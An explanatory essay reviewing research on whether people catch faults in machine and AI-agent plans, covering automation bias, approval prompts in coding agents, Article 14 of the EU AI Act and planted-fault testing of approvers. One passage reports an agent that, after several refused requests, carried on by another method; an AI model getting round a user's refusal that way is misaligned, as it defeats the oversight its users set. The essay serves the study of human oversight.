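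In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2020) tested 1,626 online workers, who either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions, about as often as an average person. About 100 people did each version of each task. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw highlighted words or a short written argument for the answer.

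Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. On the beer reviews, participants were right 89% of the time with the confidence figure alone and 88% when an explanation was added. People who saw an explanation tended to do better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. They became more willing to accept its answers but no better at telling which ones were correct. On the book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy on the AI's mistakes by about 5%, perhaps because most people found those mistakes obvious.

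Better explanations didn't solve the problem. When one of the researchers chose which phrases to highlight in the reviews, participants liked the explanations more but did not score significantly higher. Only 17 participants, about 5% of those whose comments the researchers classified, mentioned using the explanations to check the AI's reasoning. More used the highlighted words to read faster.

This fits the idea that people who see a proposal mainly look for signs that it is right, because an explanation of this kind provides those signs. The automatic group over Texas had received such an explanation. The experimenter's remark about turbulence and precipitation was true, but it drew their attention to a test that the eastern route was bound to pass.

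An explanation can also present evidence against the recommendation. Bansal and colleagues tried this by highlighting the evidence for the AI's second choice when its confidence was low. Participants then agreed with its low-confidence answers less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve. Doubt alone was not enough because most of the low-confidence answers were right. Each set of reviews had 25 of them, 18 right and seven wrong, so to break even, participants had to reject wrong answers at about two and a half times the rate at which they rejected right ones.

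Similarly, *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, found that when the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestions made more errors than people who saw none. This was true even of those who also saw the AI's reasoning or highlighted text. Among people shown only the AI's answer, tutors were wrong on 66% of the questions the AI got wrong, and online workers on 76%.

### Showing how sure the machine is

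A confidence figure can help people decide which answers to check. In each set of 50 reviews that Bansal and colleagues used, seven of the AI's eight mistakes were among the 25 answers with the lowest confidence, so a person who checked only those 25 would have looked at all but one of the mistakes.

On beer reviews, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI alone. But every group with the AI saw its confidence, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from seeing it. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), which compared several ways of supporting a decision, displaying the AI's confidence improved people's judgment by making them more likely to follow the AI when it was right and less likely when it was wrong. Questions posed by the AI also helped, but text explanations did not produce this improvement.

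All of this depends on the figure being accurate. Bansal and colleagues had to use other reviews of the same kind to correct their AI's unreliable raw confidence scores. A planning aid's designers can make the same kind of correction for ordinary weather, but they may have no examples of the cases their model leaves out. Over Texas, the testbed would have put the risk of meeting the storm at zero. A tool that scores Hanover on runway, weather and fuel could show equally high confidence in it.

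A confidence display could therefore improve judgment on most poor plans but worsen it on the brittle ones, because it would direct people's attention to the uncertain cases and away from those where the machine is confident and wrong. Some participants in the study by Bansal and colleagues used the confidence figure this way, including one who accepted any answer in which the AI's confidence was above 85%. A range of storm positions drawn on the map might work better than a single percentage, because a pilot could compare the range with what he knows about Texas weather.

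### Saying what the tool left out

Designers can also tell people what a tool leaves out. Zhang and colleagues told all 32 pilots that the software considered nothing outside the table, and encouraged them to think beyond it. This wasn't enough, since six of the eight pilots with recommendations still chose Hanover without thinking about traffic. The experiment can't show whether the instruction helped at all, because every group received it.

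A general statement like this leaves the pilot with the hard task of thinking of the missing factor that matters. Seventeen pilots wondered exactly what the software was considering, for instance whether the fuel figure included the final reserve and whether the stopping distance allowed for a technical failure. A note beside Hanover saying that nobody had checked the traffic would be more useful, but designers can write such notes only for gaps they know about.

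When designers know that a tool lacks some information but can't supply it, the tool could suggest whom to ask. Zhang and colleagues describe a proposed aid for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that recommends laboratory tests to reduce uncertainty about a patient instead of only giving a risk score. Similarly, a flight-planning tool could prompt the crew to ask air traffic control how busy Hanover is. One call would have been enough, since every pilot who asked learned that the airport was filling up.

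### Hints without a recommendation

If the recommendation causes the harm, a designer could leave it out and show only the situation. Zhang and colleagues expected that pilots would then reason from the facts to a decision instead of starting from the computer's answer and checking it. This seems to have happened in the medical emergency, where several pilots had used the hints during normal flight to prepare a plan. The preparation helped little when Hamburg closed, because most pilots had prepared for an emergency that required a quick landing.

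Four of the eight pilots with hints alone chose Hanover, even though the software didn't recommend it. This was probably partly because the software marked slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin. Pilots with the plain table saw the same runway information and dismissed it as not critical. Pilots with the hints also thought it wasn't critical, but many found the colour hard to ignore. One said, "To me, red is always intuitively, it doesn't look so good."

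A warning about one plan therefore also makes the others look better. Hanover had no red mark for traffic because the software had no column for traffic. The turbulence display had the same effect over Texas, where it made only the better route look worse. Warnings like those Layton and colleagues proposed would have the same weakness if they covered only some hazards. A pilot who avoided the eastern route over Texas because of a distance warning might then choose a route with a problem that the warnings don't cover.

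A designer can reduce this problem by having the tool warn about doubtful cases too. Zhang and colleagues describe a system for pathologists that marks regions of an image that may contain a tumour, without giving its own diagnosis. Because it includes doubtful regions, a pathologist who finds no tumour in the marked regions can be fairly sure that the rest of the image is clear. This works because the tool can search the whole image for a known hazard, so a planner facing an unlisted hazard does not get the same assurance.

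If the timing results hold up, an airline would also lose little speed by showing hints without recommendations. In an engine failure, pilots with recommendations decided about 85 seconds faster than those with the plain table, and pilots with hints alone decided about 99 seconds faster. In the medical emergency, pilots with both hints and recommendations decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, though that difference could be due to chance. When Hamburg closed, nobody was in a hurry, and pilots took about equally long with each version.

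### A machine that comments on the person's plan

The aid can instead comment while the person does the work. In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) tested such a critic with medical technologists identifying antibodies in patients' blood. Some technologists solved four cases with the critic, and others solved them without support. Those with the critic made significantly fewer misdiagnoses across the four cases (p < 0.000005).

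In one case that lay partly outside the program's competence, the technologists with the critic still tended to do better. Guerlain and colleagues attribute this to users doing the task themselves. Users then have their own reasoning to judge the computer's comments by, and the computer can catch their mistakes. A pilot who accepts a finished route has no such reasoning to judge it by. However, this result is only a trend in a single case, and the comparison was with technologists who had no help, so it doesn't show that a critic works better than a recommendation.

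A critic can miss a poor plan or object to a good one. If it misses a poor plan, the person is no worse off than without a critic, unless its silence reassures them. Wrong objections may be more dangerous, as one part of the study of contrastive explanations suggests. Participants made a choice first, and the AI then explained why its recommendation was better than their choice. They followed wrong recommendations about as often as people who had not chosen first. Earlier research had found that deciding first helps, but it probably didn't help here because the explanation argued directly against the person's own answer.

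Flight plans are also harder for a critic to check than blood tests, because a patient either has an antibody or doesn't, while many routes are acceptable. A program that flagged every difference between a pilot's route and its own would raise objections constantly, so it would have to flag only specific faults, such as too little fuel or a route too close to a storm. Drawing a full route for the critic to check also takes time, as pilots found with Pritchett and Chen's checking tool.

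### Testing a remedy where the model is wrong

The tablet version that gave hints and then recommendations looks the most promising of those that made recommendations, with three of eight pilots choosing Hanover instead of six. But three out of eight is not reliably different from six or from one, so giving hints first may have removed nearly all of the harm or none of it. If the true rates were 75% and 37.5%, researchers would need about 25 pilots in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

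They would also need cases in which the recommendation is right but pilots might still reject it. In the engine failure, 30 of the 32 pilots chose the recommended airport, including seven of the eight who saw only the table. Everyone would probably have chosen it anyway, so we can't tell from this result whether any version made pilots too suspicious. The inefficient southern route from Oakland would be a better test, because four of the ten pilots who drew their own routes chose it.

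The choice of brittle cases matters even more. A designer who knows about the Texas storm can add a warning that catches it, and a test on that storm will then show that the warning works. That test would be little evidence that the warning helps in a case like Hanover, where the missing factor was traffic. The people who write the test cases should therefore work separately from the people who design the display, and should include failures that the display can't detect. In some of these, the display should show high confidence, no warning and alternatives that all have the same fault.

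Each remedy should be tested against both the bare recommendation and no aid, with separate groups working on the same cases. If people with the remedy do better than those with the bare recommendation only when the display reveals the fault, the remedy helps them detect known hazards. An airline could still use it for that, but would have no reason to expect it to protect against undiscovered gaps in the model. If they also do better when nothing on the screen reveals the fault, the remedy has changed how people think about the plan, as Layton and colleagues hoped a choice of routes would.

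## Do people catch faults in plans written by current AI systems?

Each planning aid in the earlier experiments handled one kind of problem, but a language model will write a plan for almost any task a person can describe. Few researchers have tested whether people judge these plans better than the pilots judged the computer's routes.

### How the plan reaches a person

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks actions and carries them out with tools such as a web browser. Magentic-UI, for example, is a research agent that operates a browser for its user. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, describe how it could buy tickets to local museums. The user types in the task, and the agent drafts a list of steps. The user can edit the list, for example to make the agent buy from the museums' own websites, and then approves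 it. As it works, the agent shows descriptions and screenshots of its actions, and the user can take over the browser at any point. The agent waits for the user's approval before doing anything that can't be undone, such as making a payment. It finishes with an answer and a summary of its work.

The user therefore judges a plan, then individual actions, then a result. Pilots in the flight-planning experiment judged only a plan, because the task ended when they picked a route.

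Coding agents, which write and run software, often rely more on users approving individual actions. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, asks for approval by default before it runs a command or changes a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that some other products instead ask the user to approve the whole plan once. This interrupts users less, but they have to approve steps before seeing exactly what those steps involve. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers oversee agents by setting limits in advance, planning with them, watching them work and reviewing the results.

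### Telling a flawed plan from a sound one

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) ran the largest direct test in *Plan-Then-Execute*. In a simulation, 248 online participants worked through six everyday tasks with an agent built on OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5. The researchers chose three tasks for which the agent's plan was sound and three for which it was flawed. About half of the participants could edit each plan before the agent carried it out, and some people in each half could correct the agent's actions along the way. Everyone answered whether they trusted each plan to produce the correct outcome.

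Among the 127 people who could not edit, about 87% of answers expressed trust, whether the plan was sound or flawed. Their d′ was therefore zero, meaning they could not tell sound plans from flawed ones. The table shows the results by task. Its last two columns cover only people who could not correct the agent's actions, so they isolate the effect of editing the plan.

| Task | Agent's plan | Trusted the plan | Correct result, plan unedited | Correct result, plan open to editing |
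|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | flawed | 84% | 0% | 10% |
| Pay a credit card debt | flawed | 84% | 78% | 66% |
| Book a TV repair | flawed | 94% | 44% | 36% |
| Set and change an alarm | sound | 95% | 95% | 75% |
| Book return flights | sound | 86% | 98% | 92% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | sound | 81% | 6% | 3% |

The currency plan is the clearest case of people missing a fault. The user wanted two transactions, and the plan put both into one step. The agent could carry out only one action per step, so it left one transaction out every time. Although a tutorial had explained this rule to the participants, most trusted the plan, and only about 14 of the 121 who could edit it got the correct result.

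The other two flawed plans are weaker evidence of misplaced trust. He and colleagues graded plans against an ideal sequence of actions, but the agent often acted correctly even though one step of the plan pointed to the wrong action. People who trusted the credit card plan were right to expect that it would succeed more often than not.

In the trip to Japan, by contrast, the plan was faultless, but the agent usually selected an itinerary that did not match the request. The agent still has to interpret the steps that its user approved, and across the study, 235 of the 717 tasks with a faultless plan ended in a wrong result. When people could also correct the agent's actions, success on the Japan task rose from 6% to 23%, so they caught some errors that they could not have found by reading the plan.

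Editing also damaged sound plans. It cut the success rate by 20 percentage points on the alarm task and raised it by 10 on the currency task. If these two tasks were typical and all errors were equally harmful, letting people edit would help overall only when more than two-thirds of plans were flawed. If a flawed plan did 50 times as much harm as a spoiled sound one, the threshold would fall to about 4%. Participants who could edit also reported more mental effort, time pressure and frustration. One left most plans unchanged because "they looked fine".

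The study has no group that planned without the agent, so it can't show that seeing the agent's plan first made people overlook faults. They might have made the same mistakes in their own plans. Participants also earned only five pence for each good plan and each correct result, and no real money or appointment was at stake.

### When people can check every step

People did better in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, by Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025). Thirty participants judged plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms with two grippers. A classical search program, which was always right, wrote some of the plans. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, wrote others, half of which were wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each plan and earned a bonus for accuracy.

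Participants judged 88% of the search program's plans correctly and 76% of GPT-4o's. Someone who accepted every plan would have scored 50% on GPT-4o's. The averages don't separate wrongly accepted plans from wrongly rejected ones, but if participants accepted correct plans from GPT-4o as often as those from the search program, they must have rejected about 64% of GPT-4o's wrong ones. That gives a d′ of about 1.5, compared with zero for the everyday tasks.

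The robot problems may have been easier to judge because the page contains all the information needed. A reader can follow the balls from room to room and check whether each move is possible. People judging the plans in *Plan-Then-Execute* had to predict what software would do with each step. Participants in the robot study were also told after each plan whether it was correct, so many of them saw GPT-4o fail early, which is the same experience that protected the life-support students.

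Chen and colleagues also report that explanations raised accuracy on GPT-4o's plans to 88%. But the researchers wrote these explanations, which told participants whether each plan was correct before they accepted or rejected it. The result shows that people use accurate feedback, but little about explanations that a language model writes for its own plans. Accuracy was lower, at 69%, when people could send part of a plan back for revision, though that difference could easily be chance. Chen and colleagues suspect that some participants assumed revised plans had been corrected.

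### Comparing the machine's plans with people's own

In an older experiment, reported in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), 49 people worked out alone how to stack coloured blocks, and 48 others received a plan from GPT-4. The two groups didn't differ detectably in accuracy, time or mental workload. Three of the 48 accepted a wrong suggestion, and two submitted it as their answer.

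GPT-4 solved only about a third of such problems at the time. If its suggestions were wrong as often as its plans generally were, about 32 people received a wrong one and roughly one in ten of them accepted it. That is a lower rate than over Texas, but most people can solve a block puzzle without help, as 39 of 50 did in an earlier test. The experiment is mainly of historical interest, since people seldom need help from a planner worse than they are.

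The trial by Everett and colleagues is the better comparison for a strong system. On cases that included choosing next steps, the AI alone outscored doctors who had not yet seen its analysis. When an AI's plans are much better than its user's, a rule that encourages the user to change the AI's plans can do harm, as it did with the alarm.

Usage figures suggest that people push back on plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Developers also seem to keep more control over planning than over other work. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), and 34% of those who rated planning let the agent do it fairly independently, compared with 53% for testing.

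A rejection rate can't show whether people reject the right plans. A developer may turn down a sound plan because he has changed his mind about what he wants or prefers a different style of solution. If only 10% of plans were faulty, a 39% rejection rate would mean that most rejected plans had no fault. But the figure does show that users of coding agents don't approve every plan.

### What is new for the approver

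He and colleagues suspect that the clear, logical layout of the agent's plans misled people, because a well-organised list looks carefully thought through. Their study could not test this, since every participant saw plans in the same style. Researchers would have to put the same fault into a fluent plan and a clumsy one. The nearest evidence is that 51% of developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code.

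A plan may also cover hours of work. Suppose that each step has a 1% chance of containing a fault and that the approver catches half of the faults. A ten-step plan then goes ahead with a fault about 5% of the time, and a hundred-step plan about 39% of the time. To make the longer plan as safe as the shorter one, the approver would have to catch 95% of the faults. This calculation assumes that faults occur independently and that the approver's attention doesn't flag towards the end of the plan.

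None of these studies measured whether people miss more faults in longer plans, and many systems in use avoid the problem by keeping runs short. Pan and colleagues studied 86 agent systems in real use, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 68% of them run at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Pan and colleagues also found that 74% rely mainly on people to evaluate the results.

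The limits of a language model's competence are also harder to learn. A dispatcher who knew that the flight-planning testbed ignored forecast uncertainty could allow for it every time. GPT-4, by contrast, solved 210 of 600 block-stacking problems in 2023, but only one of the 600 when the researchers gave the actions misleading names, such as "attack" for picking up a block. The renaming did not change the logic of the problems, so a classical planner would have solved both versions. Newer models may handle such renaming, but nobody can list in advance which changes of wording or circumstance will cause errors.

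That result comes from measuring a model, and the conclusion that approvers therefore can't learn where to look is still an inference. If that inference is right, showing people examples of an agent's mistakes will protect them less than it protected the life-support students.

### Checking finished work

More studies have tested whether people find mistakes in an agent's finished work than in its plans. Someone checking software can run it and compare the output with the request. A plan has no output to check, but it is usually shorter and easier to read, so people could be better or worse at finding faults in plans than in finished work.

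Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks and an agent that wrote the code. On two tasks, the code contained a hidden fault but passed the automatic checks. Participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions. They found and fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 attempts. In 34 of the 43 failed attempts, they rated their confidence in the solution four or five out of five.

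In 65 of the 71 attempts, people tested the code further rather than simply trusting the checks. In 23 attempts, they only did something general, such as running the supplied example again or telling the agent to check its work. These tests might not reveal a fault such as the one that left refunds out of a customer's balance. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should then be zero. In 35 attempts, people ran a specific test like this that exposed the fault, but in five of those they didn't recognise what the output meant, which is the "looking-but-not-seeing" that Manzey and colleagues found.

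In this study, beginners in the programming language Python fixed 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents was not linked to fixing more faults. Python skill helped here, whereas experience gave no apparent protection in the flight-planning and helicopter experiments, perhaps because people need Python skill to devise tests of Python code.

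Feedback may have helped too. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice could explain part of the rise. People also caught half of the hidden faults that came immediately after an obvious failure, but only one of eleven when a correct piece of work came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call that comparison suggestive because the second group had only six people. The life-support students stayed warier for much longer after a single early mistake, and nobody has explained the difference.

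Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had twelve employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI, an agent that shows its plan and lets people edit and approve it, on three tasks at once. Together, the person and the agent got the wrong result in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to list tuna recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to work out the saving from annual aquarium passes.

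In a later study, the researchers compared three ways of summarising the agent's work for people who had to judge its answer. People found errors least often with a flowchart of the process. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's approach was reasonable. A sensible plan may therefore make a bad result more convincing. The researchers then built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster but made no meaningful difference to accuracy, and people who missed an error were 0.85 standard deviations more confident than before. Each of these studies had twelve participants, so the effect sizes are uncertain.

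### Requests that repeat all day

A developer who uses a coding agent may face hundreds of approval requests in one session, whereas a pilot in the flight-planning experiment made four decisions in an hour and a half. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing trouble with people's files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to the trouble in 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't show what the action would do. A request to run a short installation script, for example, looks routine, but approving it permits everything in the script.

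Users of Claude Code approve 97% of requests to carry out an action. We can't tell from this figure alone how carefully they check, since a careful reader would also approve 97 requests out of 100 if 97 were harmless. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of permission decisions among software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or delivery pressure as easily as growing trust. Refusing a request may not stop the agent from pursuing the same goal. One practitioner refused several requests, saw the agent carry on by another method, and couldn't tell whether it was still keeping to the limit they had tried to set.

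In a survey by Wu and colleagues, about 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. The figure was 70% among people who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, compared with 43% among the others. This gap remained when the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many problems they hear of and how many requests they approve. Developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve requests involving secret files or destructive commands without close review. All these figures are self-reported.

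Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

This is the best measurement so far of declining attention, but Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the moment of the dangerous request at random, so testers who had already answered 50 requests may have differed from the others. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake couldn't damage anything of their own. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published the figures to justify replacing most approval requests in Claude Code with an automatic check.

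A weak check can be worth making if it is cheap. Suppose that reading a request takes ten seconds, which costs 19 cents at $70 an hour, and that a dangerous command does $10,000 of damage. If a person stops 13.6% of dangerous commands, reading requests is worth the cost when more than about one in 7,000 is dangerous. At the 5% that Anthropic measured late in sessions, the threshold is about one in 2,600. The value of checking a request therefore depends partly on how many the person has already answered.

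The automatic check stopped 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The comparison leaves out the safe commands that the check would also have blocked, so a program that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In a separate analysis of real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users had chosen their own settings, so the two sets of sessions may have differed in other ways.

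The testers added very little to the automatic check. They refused 15% of the commands that it stopped, but only 5% (6 of 116) of those it missed. If their mistakes had been independent of the check's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116. Using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

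## What a human approval step must show before it counts as a safeguard

An approval step makes a system safer only if people reject bad plans more often than good ones. Even then, it may add little to other checks, just as Anthropic's testers added little to the company's automatic check. The European Union's AI Act and some designs for advanced AI systems still rely on human judgment without specifying how often it may fail.

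### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including those for employment, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes the July 2026 amendments, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. The provider must build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the organisation that uses it (the "deployer"), or do both.

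The article requires that overseers be able to understand the system well enough to notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the only cognitive bias that the Act mentions. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

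None of this applies yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for uses the Act itself lists as high-risk, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reports that the first date was 2 August 2026 until an amendment took effect in July 2026.

Article 14 sets no rate at which overseers must catch errors, so an approver could meet every condition it lists and still accept most bad plans. Awareness of automation bias is a particularly weak protection, since teaching students about it prevented only some of their errors in Skitka's second experiment. But the word "effectively" gives a regulator some room to ask for evidence. That evidence would have to come from the deployer's own workplace, because the number of errors that get through depends on both the provider's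 display and how many plans the deployer has each person review in a day.

### Separating planners, critics and executors

In *The Open Agency Model*, the engineer Eric Drexler proposes that people judge alternative plans for a consequential task, such as building a factory or developing a drug, instead of handing the task to one opaque agent that both plans and acts. People state a goal, several AI models write different plans for it, and independent critics, which may also be AI models, help compare the plans. Other agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with limits on time and money, while separate systems monitor the results and help people revise the plan.

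For the flight from San Francisco, one program would draw the routes, and another with a different weather model would look for weaknesses in them before the crew chose. This might have worked over Texas, because the testbed assumed the forecast would hold and had no separate program to test that assumption.

Using several critics helps only if they miss different bad plans. Suppose each critic misses 20% of bad plans. If their misses are independent, three critics together miss 0.8%. But if one bad plan in ten has a fault that none of their models covers, they miss at least 10%, however many critics there are.

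It is less clear how much people would decide. Drexler gives them "ongoing development and direction" of the systems, which doesn't require them to approve each plan, and one commenter on his post assumed that AI could evaluate plans. Another calculated that picking one plan out of N supplies at most log₂ N bits of information about what the person wants. Even someone who could read four billion proposals would supply only 32 bits by choosing one, while a single proposal may run to thousands of bytes. A person who accepts or rejects one plan supplies at most one bit, so the machine still determines almost everything in the plan.

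A third commenter wanted someone to analyze human gatekeeping with reliability engineering methods before anyone relied on it. He also pointed out that designers could add the same gatekeeping to a single agent, so it isn't a specific advantage of Drexler's scheme.

### Whether to rely on the human decision

The best argument for having a person decide is that people know things the software doesn't, such as how busy Hanover would be after Hamburg airport closed. People also have to say what they want, since a sound plan can still be wrong for them. Reading a short request takes little time, so even an approver who catches few faults may be worth having.

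The approver usually sees the plan before thinking the problem through. That can keep people from using what they know, as it seems to have done when the software recommended Hanover. AI systems can also write plans much faster than people can read them. An approver who receives fifty plans an hour has 72 seconds for each.

Having an approver can also make everyone else less careful. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economics institute, says that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea". A company that skips other checks because a person signs off may be less safe than one with no approver.

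Both sides could be right about different workplaces, because they disagree about how often approvers accept bad plans in their normal work, which each organisation can measure. An approval step should count as a safeguard if approvers reject bad plans, including those that other checks have passed, much more often than comparable sound ones, and if their rejections stop the plan. If a coding agent reaches the same goal by another route after a refusal, its approval step fails the second condition, however alert the user is.

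### How many bad plans get through

If a share q of proposed plans is bad, and approvers accept a share a of the bad ones, the share of proposals that are bad and go ahead is

q × a.

Suppose that 1 plan in 200 is bad. If approvers accept 40% of bad plans, as the automatic group did over Texas, 1 proposed plan in 500 will be bad and still be approved. If they accept 10%, the rate falls to 1 in 2,000. An office that handles 50 plans a day would approve a bad one every ten working days at the first rate and every forty at the second. Whether either rate is tolerable depends on the costs, as did the break-even share of brittle cases.

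The rate at which approvers accept bad plans is of little use without the rate at which they reject good ones. The table shows four kinds of approver who each review 10,000 plans, 50 of them bad.

| Approver | Accepts of bad plans | Rejects of sound plans | Bad plans that go ahead | Sound plans rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 50 | 0 |
| Ordinary | 40% | 10% | 20 | 995 |
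| Warier, with the same judgment | 10% | 40% | 5 | 3,980 |
| Better judgment | 10% | 10% | 5 | 995 |

Counting only wrong acceptances misses how many sound plans each of the last two approvers rejects. The warier one stops 15 more bad plans than the ordinary one but rejects 2,985 more sound plans, or 199 for each extra bad plan stopped. The extra caution is worthwhile only if accepting a bad plan does more than 199 times as much harm as rejecting a sound one. The benefit might not last in practice, because people who keep having their sound plans rejected will look for ways around the approver.

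### Planting faults

To learn these rates, an organisation has to put flawed plans among the real ones and see what approvers do with them. If it relied on real plans alone and 1 in 200 was bad, it would need about 6,000 plans to collect 30 bad ones, and it would miss any that approvers wrongly accepted but that happened to end well.

The planted faults should resemble ones that could do harm, starting with faults from real incidents and near misses. Some should be omissions, such as a missing refund or an unchecked destination, because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't on the page. Some must pass every automatic check, since the reviewer is there to catch what those checks miss. The organisation must also include plans that experts have agreed are sound, a few of them odd-looking, to measure how often reviewers wrongly reject a plan.

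The cleanest test compares a sound plan with a copy that has a single fault, such as a route that passes 5 miles from a storm instead of 40. Each approver sees one version, chosen at random. If 45% reject the faulty version and 39% reject the sound one, approvers have hardly detected the fault. Without the sound version for comparison, someone who rejects plans at random 39% of the time, the rate at which users turn down Claude Code's plans, would appear to catch 39% of planted faults. Asking approvers for their reasons also helps distinguish those who saw the fault from those who rejected the plan for another reason, like the two pilots who avoided Hanover only because they preferred Berlin.

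Faulty plans planted to test approvers should arrive through the normal channel, at ordinary hours, in the same style as real plans and at unpredictable intervals. A made-up flight number or an unfamiliar customer would give them away, so it is safer to alter a real request and keep the sound plan ready. If an approver accepts a faulty plan, the software must stop it before it is carried out. Approvers should know that the organisation plants faults but not when, which is fairer to them than secret testing. An approver might mistake a real emergency for a test, so approvers must treat every plan as real.

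Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, show that hospitals can run such a test. They slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a breast screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer did not become noticeably more common. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in one session. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in their normal work, according to *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*, and far fewer of the same cancers in the single session, according to Evans and colleagues. An approver's score on a training course full of bad plans may therefore greatly overstate how well they would catch bad plans in normal work, where such plans are rarer.

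### How many planted faults are enough

Suppose an airline wants to know whether a new display cuts wrong acceptances from 40% to 10%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% threshold in both directions, each group needs

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 × 0.75) + 0.84 × √(0.4 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9)]² ÷ (0.4 − 0.1)²,

or about 32 people who each meet one planted fault. The 0.25 is the average of the two rates. Fisher's exact test is stricter and needs about 38. Giving 16 people two faults each would provide less information, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

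A perfect record proves less than it seems to. If an approver catches all 30 planted faults, the highest miss rate m that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − m)³⁰ = 0.05,

which makes m about 9.5%. To show that the miss rate is below 1%, the approver would have to catch about 300 in a row. An office that handles 50 plans a day and plants one for every 100 would need 60 working days for the 30 and 600 for the 300. It can get there faster by pooling its approvers, but the average may then hide one person who accepts everything.

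### Why people miss rare faults

The radiologists' result fits a large body of research on searching for rare things. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a tool among overlapping, see-through photographs. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. When tools were rare, people also decided faster that there was nothing to find.

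*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before they reported one, but they were about as good at telling targets from other things as when targets were common. The shift may be smaller than estimated, because small studies reported larger effects and the researchers could not get usable data for more than half of the eligible comparisons.

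An approver who rejects most bad plans in a test may accept many more of them at work, where bad plans are rarer. Suppose an approver accepts 90% of sound plans and 10% of bad ones in a test where half the plans are bad. At work, where 1 plan in 200 is bad, the approver becomes more lenient and accepts 99% of sound plans. Under signal detection theory, the approver would then accept 41% of bad plans, even with the same ability to judge them.

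It is partly reasonable for approvers to become more lenient when bad plans are rare. An approver who only wanted to minimise mistakes would accept about 78% of the bad plans, because when bad plans are this rare, nearly every rejection is a mistake. Letting through only 10% of them makes sense if accepting a bad plan does 199 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. So if an organisation wants its approvers to be stricter than their experience suggests, it has to tell them how much harm a bad plan does.

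People's chance of spotting a target seems to depend on how rare that kind of target is. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game about finding illegal items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If 1 plan in 200 is bad and bad plans come in ten equally common kinds, each kind appears in 1 plan in 2,000, or 0.05%.

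The people in these studies looked for objects in pictures rather than approving plans, and a planning fault may be easier or harder to recognise than a shape in a cluttered image. The Anthropic testers' falling refusal rate is consistent with an effect of rarity, but tiredness could produce the same decline.

### False threats in airport X-rays

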